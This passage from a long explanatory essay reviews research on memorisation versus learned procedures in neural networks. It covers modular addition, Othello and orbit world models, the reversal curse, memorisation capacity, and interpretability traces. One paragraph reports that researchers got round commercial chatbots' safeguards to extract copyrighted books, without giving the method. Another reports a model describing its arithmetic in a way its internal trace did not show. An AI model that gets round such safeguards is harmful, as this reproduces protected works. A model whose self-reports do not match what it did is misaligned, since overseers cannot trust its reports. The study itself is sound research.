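Σ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*) / 113), for *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Each of the five terms reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer. A single term would not be enough, because some wrong answers score almost as high. With *k* = 14 alone, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. If all five terms are added with equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and that wrong answer scores only 1.4.

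Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. Removing the five key waves from its output reduced its performance to chance, while removing everything else cut its error by 70 per cent. For the first 1,400 passes of training, the network memorised its sums. Over the next 8,000, it gradually came to rely on the waves, although its accuracy on new sums stayed low. Accuracy jumped only in the last stage, when the remains of the memorised table disappeared. The cause was weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks all the weights and so favours a compact procedure over a large table. Nanda and colleagues' networks never generalised without weight decay or something similar, although the million-step run of Power and colleagues did.

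The same network therefore held a table early in training and a procedure later, with perfect scores on its training sums in both periods. This is strong evidence that training on stored examples can produce more than retrieval. The procedure covers only the network's 113 symbols, because a 114th would have no place on the circles. The result for one network also may not hold for another. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which different training settings led to quite different mechanisms. But *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies why the circles reliably emerge from random starting weights, even in a simpler type of network.

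### Othello from lists of moves

A sum contains everything its answer depends on, but a list of moves in the board game Othello does not directly show who owns each square. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour several times, so working out who owns a square requires tracking these changes through the list of moves.

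Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer to continue lists of Othello moves. The training data contained only the names of the squares played in 20 million games of random legal moves, without the board or the rules. In new games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. The researchers then trained another copy without any games that began on C5, one of the four possible opening squares. Its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent, so memorised sequences cannot explain its performance.

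Li and colleagues tested whether the network kept track of the board with a probe, a small separate network that learns to read the state of the board from the main network's internal numbers (its activations). The best probe misread 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with about 26 per cent when the main network was untrained. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later showed that the network records each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. When discs are labelled this way, a weighted sum of the activations is enough to recover the board.

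A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues also altered the activations until the probe's output for one disc changed. If the network used its record of the board, its predictions should then fit the changed board. They did, averaging 0.12 errors in the set of legal moves, compared with 2.68 when the original predictions were checked against that board. The method worked just as well for boards that no legal game could produce, which therefore could not have been in the training data.

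The main objection is that the network seems to update this record with many narrow rules instead of one general rule. A human programmer would write the rule for trapping discs once and apply it from any square in all eight directions. In 2024, other researchers found that individual units in the network, called neurons, seemed to handle particular cases. For example, one neuron responded when a disc had just landed on A4 and both B4 and C4 were occupied, and it marked B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's.

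Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched for such rules automatically. In one of the eight layers, short rules about the board described 913 of the 2,048 neurons well. They then switched off the neurons for one pattern that makes a move legal. For squares away from the centre, the move lost at least 99 per cent of its probability in 7.7 per cent of cases, compared with 0.8 per cent when a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons therefore do roughly what their rules describe, but other parts of the network usually compensate when they are switched off.

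A large set of local rules is still a procedure, because together the rules can work out boards that were never stored. But the network has to learn each case separately, so it may have no rule for a pattern that was rare in training. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that the total probability the network gave to illegal moves rose during the game and reached 7.1 per cent at move 58. This is a stricter measure than whether the network's first choice is legal. The paper does not identify the cause, but gaps in the local rules are one possible explanation.

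*MetaOthello* (2026) trained networks on two versions of Othello with conflicting rules. The networks used one shared record of the board for both versions, and a small separate signal determined which rules they applied. Positions where the two versions differed were rare, so an ordinary test would consist mostly of positions where they agreed. The networks' behaviour in those positions revealed almost nothing about how they would handle the ones where the versions differed.

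### Championship games and taxi routes

Li and colleagues also trained a network on about 112,000 championship games, and its first choice was illegal 5.17 per cent of the time. Keyon Vafa of Harvard University and colleagues examined both kinds of network in 2024. As Cao and colleagues recount, the championship network might predict a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. When Vafa's team replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. The network trained on random games did not have these problems. Its data was both far more plentiful and more varied, so the comparison does not show which difference mattered.

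In the same 2024 paper, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa's team trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The next turn that a model proposed was nearly always possible, but the street map reconstructed from its routes included streets that do not exist. The model also failed when forced to take detours. A driver with a correct map can recover from a detour because the best route to the destination depends only on where the car is now. A system that continues familiar sequences of turns may be unable to find a new route after a turn that taxi drivers would not normally make.

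### Planetary orbits and the law of gravity

In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler showed that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force,

F = G*m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub> / *r*²,

where *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are the masses of the sun and the planet, *r* is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also covers situations that have nothing to do with planets. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would get from Kepler to Newton.

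Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions. The researchers then fine-tuned it, training it further on a small amount of data, to give the force on a planet at each point of its path. For our own solar system, they supplied 1 per cent of the true forces, and the transformer predicted the rest poorly.

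In a larger test with thousands of simulated systems, the researchers used software that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. It found a different formula for each of five samples of the network's predictions. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*<sub>1</sub>)), which does not depend on distance. For comparison, the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a program that simply looked up the two most similar stored cases. The software recovered Newton's law from all five samples of that program's predictions. Looking up answers was enough when the program had the right description of the state, so the transformer's problem was more basic than a failure to find a formula.

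One possible objection is that the network could not have learned a planet's mass from its orbit, because in these simulations a heavy planet and a light one follow practically the same path. Vafa and colleagues largely allowed for this in two tests, and the network failed both. In the larger test, the fine-tuning data included two force values from each test system, which in principle determines the effect of the masses and leaves only the effect of distance. In the other, on our own solar system, they scaled the forces so that mass dropped out.

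#### A probe for inductive bias

Vafa and colleagues also developed a more general test, based on the idea of inductive bias from the previous section. They fine-tune a model on many small data sets and examine how it fills in the cases that the data leave open. A model that has learned a world should fill them in according to the states of that world.

In their simplest example, a walker moves left or right along a line of five positions, starting at the first. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end at the second position. The researchers assign each position a 0 or a 1 at random, fine-tune the network on 100 sequences with these labels and ask it to label new ones. They repeat this with 100 sets of labels and calculate two measures:

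- **Respecting states** is the share of pairs of sequences with the same end position that receive the same label.
- **Distinguishing states** is one minus the share of pairs with different end positions that receive the same label.

Both measures are necessary, because a network that labelled everything 1 would respect states perfectly but distinguish none. Vafa and colleagues rescaled the measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is the score of an uninformative model. A transformer that had learned to predict the walker's moves scored 0.48 for respecting states and 0.68 for distinguishing them, although the move it rated most likely was always legal. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92, so the result depends on the network's design as well as the data.

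For Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62. The same network without any training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84, so by this measure training on 20 million games had not given it a bias towards the board. The trained network was also worse at distinguishing two boards that allowed the same legal moves (0.46) than other pairs (0.63). This is a natural result of its training, which rewarded it only for getting the legal moves right.

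These scores do not necessarily contradict Li and colleagues' finding that the board can be read from the network, because the two tests measure different things. To predict random labels, a network must recognise when two boards are exactly the same, and one misread square could prevent a match. The earlier training clearly helped on more natural tasks. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to judge whether black or white had more discs, it was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent without training on Othello. The network had learned a good deal about the board but did not rely on it for every new task.

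#### Kepler or Newton

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, Stanford University, February 2026) traces the failure on orbits to the design of the experiment, starting with how the transformer received positions. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word. At the start of training, the network had no information about which bins were close together, and it learned this only roughly from the data. When Liu and colleagues tried to read positions from the network's internal representation of the bins, a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. The network was unlikely to find a law that depends on distance because it could not represent distance accurately.

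In smaller experiments with a point moving back and forth along a line, they measured how this map of space improves. If R² is the share of the variation in true position that can be read from the network, *D* the number of training items and *V* the number of bins, then

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × *D*<sup>−1.15</sup> × *V*<sup>1.33</sup>.

Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Using fewer bins reduces the data needed but makes the predictions coarser.

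The network can also be given the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of bins. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found it worked less well. Liu and colleagues explain that this happens because the network predicts each position from its own earlier predictions, so small errors build up until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. They added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to correct such errors. With the right amount of noise, the network predicted better with ordinary numbers than with bins for every amount of data they tried.

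Even then, the network did not find Newton's law until Liu and colleagues changed how much of the past it could see. In Newtonian mechanics, two recent positions are enough to calculate the next one. For a short time step Δ*t*,

**r**(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2**r**(*t*) − **r**(*t* − Δ*t*) + **a**(*t*)Δ*t*²,

where **r** is the planet's position and **a** its acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line at the same speed, and the third is the bend that gravity adds. A network that sees only two positions has to work out this bend. One that sees a hundred can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue along it. Liu and colleagues used probes to look for both kinds of quantity, and measured how much of the variation in each one the best probe could recover:

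| Positions visible to the network | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The ellipse-fitting network made better long-range predictions, because averaging over many positions makes it less sensitive to noise. It had also learned something true, since undisturbed planets do move in ellipses. But after a collision the planet would leave its old ellipse, and fitting its earlier positions would give wrong predictions, whereas a network that calculated forces could carry on from the last two positions. This is another case of the gap between observation and intervention, and training only on undisturbed orbits does not penalize a network for it.

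Liu and colleagues argue convincingly that the original design hindered the network. But their evidence does not fully answer Vafa and colleagues, who tested whether a network would apply Newton's law to a new task. Liu and colleagues tested whether a probe could read the force from the activations, and they did not fine-tune their networks to predict forces. Their suns also all had the same mass, so the force on a given planet depended only on its position. More importantly, they limited the network to two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law. A scientist studying an unknown system could reasonably try the same limit, because the assumption that the near future depends on the recent past is very general. But the scientist could not tell from good predictions whether the limit was right, because in this case the network without Newton's law predicted better.

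### Relations between invented people

Experiments on relations use invented names, like Dorva and Melk in the first section. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated families from a million possible names and trained small language models on sentences about them. The training sentences gave both directions of each relation, such as "A is the father of B" and "B is the son of A". The models then had to complete "A is the father of B. B is the son of ..." for people who had not appeared in training.

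Accuracy rose from close to zero with 2,000 training families to 95 per cent with 10,000. It was only 13.5 per cent when each of the 10,000 families appeared in one wording of its paragraph instead of ten. Models with two layers could reach about 85 per cent. As the number of families grew, the models became better at applying the rule but worse at answering questions about particular people from their training data. Zhu and colleagues attribute this decline to limited capacity, since adding layers helped.

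This looks like a switch from stored facts to a rule, but the rule may have nothing to do with fathers and sons. The prompt contains only two names, so a model could answer correctly by repeating the one it has not just used. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that such shortcuts are possible, and most of their results come from single training runs. They also tested a harder relation, in which A is the father of B, B is the father of C and the model has to infer that A is C's grandfather. Accuracy was near zero with 50,000 families and 47.6 per cent with 100,000. A model that picked at random between the two names other than A would score about 50 per cent. The sharp rise shows that the models learned something they could apply to new names, but not that they learned the meaning of "grandfather".

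#### Why "A is B" does not give "B is A"

In 2023, researchers reported that language models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often could not answer questions that required "B is A", a failure they named the reversal curse. This suggests that the models do not understand that "father" and "son" describe the same relationship from opposite ends, though they may understand it and only be able to recall the names in the order they learned them.

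Zhu and colleagues tested the two explanations against each other. Suppose a model has read only that Dorva is the father of Melk. The question "Who is the son of Dorva?" requires it to turn "father" into "son", but the names come in the same order as in training, Dorva then Melk. The question "Who is the father of Melk?" uses the original word and reverses the names. If the models had not learned what the relation means, they should have found the first question harder. Instead, they did well on questions like the first, with accuracy above 95 per cent in the best settings, and much worse on the second kind. The same gap appeared with "friend", a relation that is the same in both directions.

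The gap arises because predicting each word from the words before it strengthens the step from Dorva to Melk, but nothing in that sentence trains the step back. When the training text stated people's jobs in both orders, the gap almost disappeared. It was also nearly absent in a diffusion language model, which does not generate text from left to right. For most purposes, then, the reversal curse is better evidence that recall is unreliable than that the model has not learned the relation. Either way, the user does not get the answer, and a system that depends on facts stated in only one order could fail without warning.

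#### Rules with exceptions

Many real relations also have exceptions. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, study a ranking in which A beats B, B beats C and so on down to G, except that E beats C. A good learner should remember the exception and still infer that B beats F. They analysed a kernel machine, the example-comparing program from the previous section. For a pair it has not seen, its output is the difference between the ranks it assigns to the two items, so here too comparing with stored examples amounts to applying a general rule.

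How the model represents a pair determines whether it can also learn the exception. A model that treats the two items separately learns the ranking but cannot store the exception, while one that treats every pair as a single unit becomes a lookup table and cannot generalise. A model between these extremes can do both, but with some settings, learning the exception causes errors on other pairs. Cheng and Lippl found errors of the kind they predicted when they fine-tuned language models on similar rankings. Engineers who respond to each failure by adding unusual cases to the training data can therefore cause errors on questions the model would otherwise have answered correctly.

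### From small networks to large models

These experiments refute the general claim that a network trained on stored examples can only return something close to them. They are much weaker evidence about any particular ability of a large model. The small networks were trained on little except examples of their rule, while examples of a given rule may be rare in the vast amount of text used to train a large model. Zhu and colleagues tested slightly more realistic conditions using the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained on ordinary text and released in 2019. It initially completed 6 per cent of the father-and-son statements correctly, rising to 38 per cent after further training on 30,000 invented families and 99 per cent after 50,000. The sharp rise can therefore also occur in a model that has already been trained on ordinary text, though this one is tiny by current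 standards.

Vafa and colleagues tried a version of the orbit test on three large reasoning models of 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five simulated solar systems, a model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the others. The prompt stated that the planet was orbiting a sun but not that the numbers to be predicted were forces. Newton's law must have appeared many times in the training text of all three models, yet most of their predictions were poor, and the formulas that best fitted those predictions were wrong. The test shows that having a law in the training text does not guarantee that a model will recognise where it applies. But the test was very small, and newer models have since replaced all three, so it is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

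Larger models are also harder to inspect. Nanda and colleagues needed much manual work to understand one layer that performed one operation, and they looked for circles only after noticing regular patterns in its weights. In a large model, many mechanisms work at once, and nobody has a list of the rules it should contain.

The contrast between random and championship Othello games may apply more directly to driving. A record of ordinary driving resembles the championship games, because people mostly act sensibly and seldom end up in the situations that follow a strange move. A network trained on such a record could predict the next action very well and still have a poor model of what to do after a mistake. To check for this, testers would have to put the system into those situations deliberately, as Vafa's team did with detours.

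## What is found inside large language models: stored text, facts and computed steps

Developers of large language models often publish a model's size and the rough size of its training text. Comparing the two is the most direct test of the claim that a language model is a database of its training text.

### How much text the weights can hold

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the capacity of small models by training them on random strings. Each string had 64 symbols from a vocabulary of 2,048, so recording one symbol takes 11 bits. Because random strings have no pattern, a model can only get better at predicting them by storing them. If a model gives the right symbol a probability of *p*, recording that symbol with the model's help takes −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits. At a probability of 1/2,048 this is the full 11 bits. At 0.5 it is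 one bit, so the model must have stored the other ten. The total saving over all the strings is the amount the model has memorised.

The total grew with the number of strings until it reached a ceiling of about 3.6 bits per weight. Each weight took up 16 bits of computer memory. Doubling this to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

Morris and colleagues give the example of a recent model with 8 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). At 3.6 bits per weight, the model could hold 3.6 gigabytes, or about one bit for every 520 training tokens. At about four bytes per token, its training text would fill 60 terabytes, nearly 17,000 times the model's capacity. Morris and colleagues put the text at only 7 terabytes, but even that is more than 1,900 times the capacity.

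The 3.6-bit figure comes from models with at most 20 million weights, so applying it to 8 billion is a long extrapolation. Other methods give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per weight, based on invented facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits in another family of small models. The conclusion does not depend on the exact number, because 8 billion weights of 16 bits each occupy 16 gigabytes, and nobody can compress 7 terabytes of ordinary text into that space without losing most of it.

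Morris and colleagues then trained models on short passages from the web, after removing duplicates. A model trained on very few passages could complete any of them word for word from the first half. As the text outgrew their capacity, the models stored less about each passage and became better at predicting new text. Models trained on the largest collections completed passages from their training data no more often than passages they had never seen. Some endings are predictable, so completing a passage word for word does not prove that a model memorised it. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room to store its examples separately has to find what they have in common.

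### Whole books

The training text of commercial models contains many duplicates, especially of famous books, and models memorise repeated passages much more easily. In *Memorization* (2025), Ma, Domingo and colleagues reconstructed nearly all of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* from Meta's open model Llama 3 70B after giving it only the first 500 tokens. They recovered more from popular books than from obscure ones. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) compared 200 books across 14 models and found the same pattern. Llama 3 and 3.1 70B appeared to have memorised most of several books and all of a few.

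Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reciting copyrighted text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them in August and September 2025. They supplied a few opening words of a book and repeatedly asked for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied at once, while the other two did so only after the researchers had got round their safeguards. To avoid counting chance resemblances, the researchers counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly and came in the right order. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

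| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage (words) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 |

The settings differed between models, so the table's scores are not a ranking. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, and its low score may reflect this refusal more than what its weights store. As a check, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models were trained, and none could continue it.

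The amounts for *Harry Potter* are not typical. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that Llama was already known to have memorised, yet most of their attempts recovered 10 per cent or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, however, reproduced at least 94 per cent of four books, including *1984* and *Frankenstein*. GPT-4.1 had kept something of the story of *A Game of Thrones*, since it wrote scenes with the right characters and events, but it did not reproduce a single passage long enough to count.

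These results are consistent with the limit on capacity. The first *Harry Potter* book, at about 80,000 words, takes up roughly half a megabyte, so 3.6 gigabytes could hold about 7,000 books of that length. A large model can therefore store thousands of books word for word, but only a tiny fraction of its training text.

#### Two courts on whether a model contains copies

In November 2025, courts in London and Munich reached opposite conclusions about whether a model contains the works it was trained on. In the London case, the photo agency Getty Images argued that Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images, was itself an infringing copy. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich*, the High Court rejected this argument because the model's weights do not store the protected works.

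A week later, the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, which manages rights for German songwriters, against OpenAI. The court counted both the lyrics memorised in the model and the lyrics in its answers as reproductions (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*). German law allows copying for text and data mining, but the law firm CMS reports that the court found OpenAI's training had taken in the lyrics themselves, not just abstract information derived from them. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending before a higher court.

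The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the courts considered different kinds of model and different works. The extraction experiments suggest that even for a single model, whether it contains a copy depends on the work. For practical purposes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet contained *1984*, but Ahmed and colleagues could not extract the full text of most of the other books they tried.

### Stored facts that a model cannot recall

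A model can also store a fact without having memorised any particular sentence about it. If it gives a wrong answer, the fact may be missing from its weights, or the model may have stored it but failed to retrieve it for that question. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google Research and the Technion in Israel, presents a way to distinguish these cases. The study tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and collected more than four million answers.

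Calderon and colleagues tested whether a model had encoded a given fact, for example that the band Oasis played its first concert at the Boardwalk club. They gave the model the Wikipedia passage that states the fact, cut off just before the answer, and asked it to continue. In a second version, they replaced the last sentence with a direct question. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so that it could not work the fact out from others. They counted the fact as encoded if most of the model's answers to either version were right.

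To test recall, the researchers removed the passage and asked where Oasis first played and who first played at the Boardwalk, wording each question two ways. They counted a model as knowing the fact only if it usually answered all four versions correctly.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but without reasoning they failed the recall test on between a quarter and a third of them. When they could reason first, they still failed on 11 or 12 per cent. Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5 per cent of the facts from little-read pages and 99.5 per cent of those from popular pages, but it could directly recall only 63.3 per cent of the encoded rare facts, compared with 84.6 per cent of the encoded popular ones.

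Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from how they are defined. Suppose a model had an independent 85 per cent chance of passing each question. It would pass at least one of two encoding questions 98 per cent of the time, but all four recall questions only 52 per cent of the time. That difference would not reflect how the model stores facts. Real questions about the same fact are not independent, but the example is still a reason for some caution about the size of the gap.

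Other results in the study do not have this problem. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of its encoded facts when the question followed the order of the Wikipedia text, and 74 per cent when the question reversed it. Reversal made no model noticeably worse at multiple-choice questions. This is the reversal curse in much larger models than those of Zhu and colleagues, and it again looks like a failure of recall. Reasoning also helped the newer models recall 40 to 65 per cent of the encoded facts they could not recall directly, but at most 20 per cent of the facts they had not encoded. These simple facts needed no chain of deductions, so the reasoning text probably helped the models recall what was already in their weights. This finding fits Kambhampati's comparison with muttering to jog one's memory.

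These models therefore store many facts, as the critics say, but they are poor databases. A database returns the same record whichever field the user searches by. Wikipedia is also a favourable test, because developers use it heavily in training. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a much larger collection, would take about a trillion weights.

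### Which documents and weights an answer depends on

If a model only looked things up, its answer to a mathematics question should depend on documents that contain the answer. Domingos's formula expresses a network's output as a sum of contributions from its training examples. Researchers can estimate similar contributions for an actual language model using influence functions, which approximate how the model's answer would change if a particular document had carried more or less weight in training.

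In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Laura Ruis and colleagues traced which training documents most influenced the answers of two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and each question depended on a largely different set of documents. For simple mathematical problems, such as finding the slope of a line, the influential documents usually did not contain the answer. A document that mattered for one problem tended to matter for others of the same type with different numbers. Many of these documents showed how to do the calculation, in a formula or computer code.

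The researchers could examine only a small sample of the training text, so the answers to the mathematical problems may have been in the rest. But the same sample contained many of the factual answers, so its size doesn't easily explain the difference between the two kinds of question. The difference suggests that these older models looked up facts but learned methods from worked examples.

#### Removing the weights used for recitation

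Researchers at Goodfire, a company that develops tools for inspecting AI models, tried to separate memorisation from reasoning in a model's weights (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025, *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*). They used curvature, which measures how sharply a model's error rises when its weights move in a given direction.

Suppose a combination of weights is used only to recite one poem. Changing it ruins the recitation but does not affect other text, so its curvature is high for the poem and close to zero on average. A combination that handles grammar matters a little for almost every sentence, so its average curvature is higher. Sorting the combinations by average curvature should therefore put general skills at the top and individual memories at the bottom.

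Merullo and colleagues tested this on OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion weights and public training text. In one layer, memorised passages activated the bottom half of the list 23 per cent more strongly than other text did. When the researchers removed the lowest part of the list from selected layers, the model recited much less of its training text. Its logical reasoning survived and in some cases improved. It could still find facts in a passage it was given, but it was worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts from its weights.

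Merullo and colleagues conclude from the damage to arithmetic that it relies on specialised parts of the weights, whether or not the model has memorised the particular sum. Low average curvature shows only that ordinary text seldom uses a mechanism. A procedure for adding numbers, such as the circle in the small networks of the previous section, would also have low average curvature in a model trained mostly on prose. Finding out how a model adds requires tracing a sum through the network.

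### Tracing an inference and a sum

A March 2025 study in Anthropic's research series *Transformer Circuits Thread* traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku produced individual answers. The researchers built a substitute for parts of the network, using units that are easier to interpret, and recorded which units activated which others. They then checked the resulting diagram by changing the corresponding activity in the original model.

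In one example, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The diagram showed units for Dallas activating units for Texas, which helped activate units for the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas activity with California activity, the model answered Sacramento. Changing the state would not have had this effect if the model had only stored a link between Dallas and Austin. The diagram also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have used a stored association and a two-step inference at the same time.

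In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed that researchers can trace such steps through a network's own neurons, without building a substitute. For the same kind of question, they found small groups of neurons for the step from city to state, and could change the model's answer by altering those neurons. The model has stored all the facts in this example, but it combines them by a rule that also works for other cities.

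There are at least three accounts of how language models add numbers. In one of them, Anthropic's trace of 36 + 59, one path estimated the size of the sum and another worked out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. If the estimate is 92, give or take four, the only number in that range that ends in 5 is 95. The second path is a small table, since there are only a hundred pairs of final digits, but combining it with an estimate lets the model answer sums it never stored. If the estimate is too far off, this method should produce a recognisable error, in which the last digit is right but the answer is wrong by a multiple of ten.

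When Anthropic's researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described carrying the one, as taught in school, but no such step appeared in the trace. The model had evidently learned to explain addition from text and to perform it through practice, so its description did not show how it had reached the answer. This supports Kambhampati's doubts about treating a model's written steps as a record of its reasoning, though here the explanation came after the answer.

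In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported that several medium-sized models represent numbers on a helix, a spiral that combines circles with a straight line, and add them by rotation. This resembles the clock-like method of Nanda and colleagues' small network, except that the line also represents the size of the numbers. In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues had described a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm. In their account, many neurons each respond to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range, and together make the right answer more likely.

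The three accounts overlap a good deal. Position on a circle can supply the last digit, and a neuron that responds to a range of results can supply the approximate size. The accounts differ mainly over whether these parts form one procedure or many separate rules. Separate rules could leave gaps for unusual numbers, as they may for rare patterns in the Othello network.

### What a concept looks like in a large model

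For several years, most researchers thought individual neurons were the wrong place to look for concepts. In a well-known example, a neuron in an image-recognition network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Researchers therefore trained additional networks to separate the concepts.

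In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who had helped to establish that view, rejected much of it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He now thinks the neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape found in both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which cites a report in MIT Technology Review. He then examined Qwen3-32B, an open language model, counting each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. He estimated that about 90 per cent of these have one main job, 7 per cent have two related jobs and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained.

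His examples show that a neuron's category can have a clear centre and loose edges. One neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Another began by detecting the letters "iy", grew during training to detect "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain either sequence of letters. Matching surface text alone would not explain that last change.

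In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire tested whether descriptions of neurons hold for new text. They used AI agents to write a short description of what each neuron in another Qwen model does. Using only the description, a second model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. The agents could also write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the neurons respond to categories rather than to particular stored passages, although the comparison with random text was an easy test.

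By definition, a neuron represents a concept only if it responds to the right things and the network uses it in further inference. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, therefore examined what neurons add to a model's output, and tested their findings by switching neurons off. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of sampled cases or fewer. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B makes the word "John" more likely, whether the text refers to the author of the fourth Gospel or to John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. This neuron has a single, readable function, but it concerns a name rather than a person, so a readable neuron need not correspond to a concept people would find useful.

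Shone and Dunlap also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong. The neurons involved mostly represent related ideas, and the model reaches the fact by several paths. This is another difference from a database, where deleting one record removes the fact. A trace that finds one path to an answer may therefore have missed others that would produce the same answer without it.

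#### How far inspection can be trusted

A pattern that researchers find in a network may have no effect on its output. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a signal for cars spread across a group of neurons for dogs, and assumed that later layers recombined it. Cammarata now reports that nothing in the network uses that combination. Standard tools for extracting concepts can even score well on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Swapping Texas for California is much stronger evidence than finding a pattern that looks like Texas, because the swap changes the answer as expected if the explanation is correct.

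Successful traces may also be unrepresentative. Anthropic's researchers estimated that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the clearest cases. The inference about Dallas shows that the model can combine two facts internally, but not how often it does so when a stored association would be enough.

The newer results on neurons have drawn similar objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor*, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings. Part of the case for neurons is that few of them matter at a time. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activity they tested, and the model's error rose by only 2.9 per cent.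 But when inneratom-ai repeated the test on 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), the results varied widely. For the same increase in error, the smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9 per cent of its neurons for each token. The largest needed 21.5 per cent, which was about twenty times as many neurons because it has so many more in total.

Explaining even one word of a large model's output may therefore involve a very large number of readable parts. A full explanation of one answer would still not show that the model takes the same steps when the question's wording or numbers change.

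## Tests that change familiar questions

Kambhampati proposed testing whether a model is recalling answers by renaming the objects in a planning problem, and the same idea works for any question a model can already answer. New names or numbers should cause errors if the model relies on stored text, but make little difference if it has learned how to work out the answer. Researchers can run such tests on commercial models without seeing their weights or training data.

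Here is a school problem. Mira fills 4 boxes with 6 candles each, then gives away 5. How many candles does she have left? The answer is 19. In each version below, one wrong answer would be especially informative.

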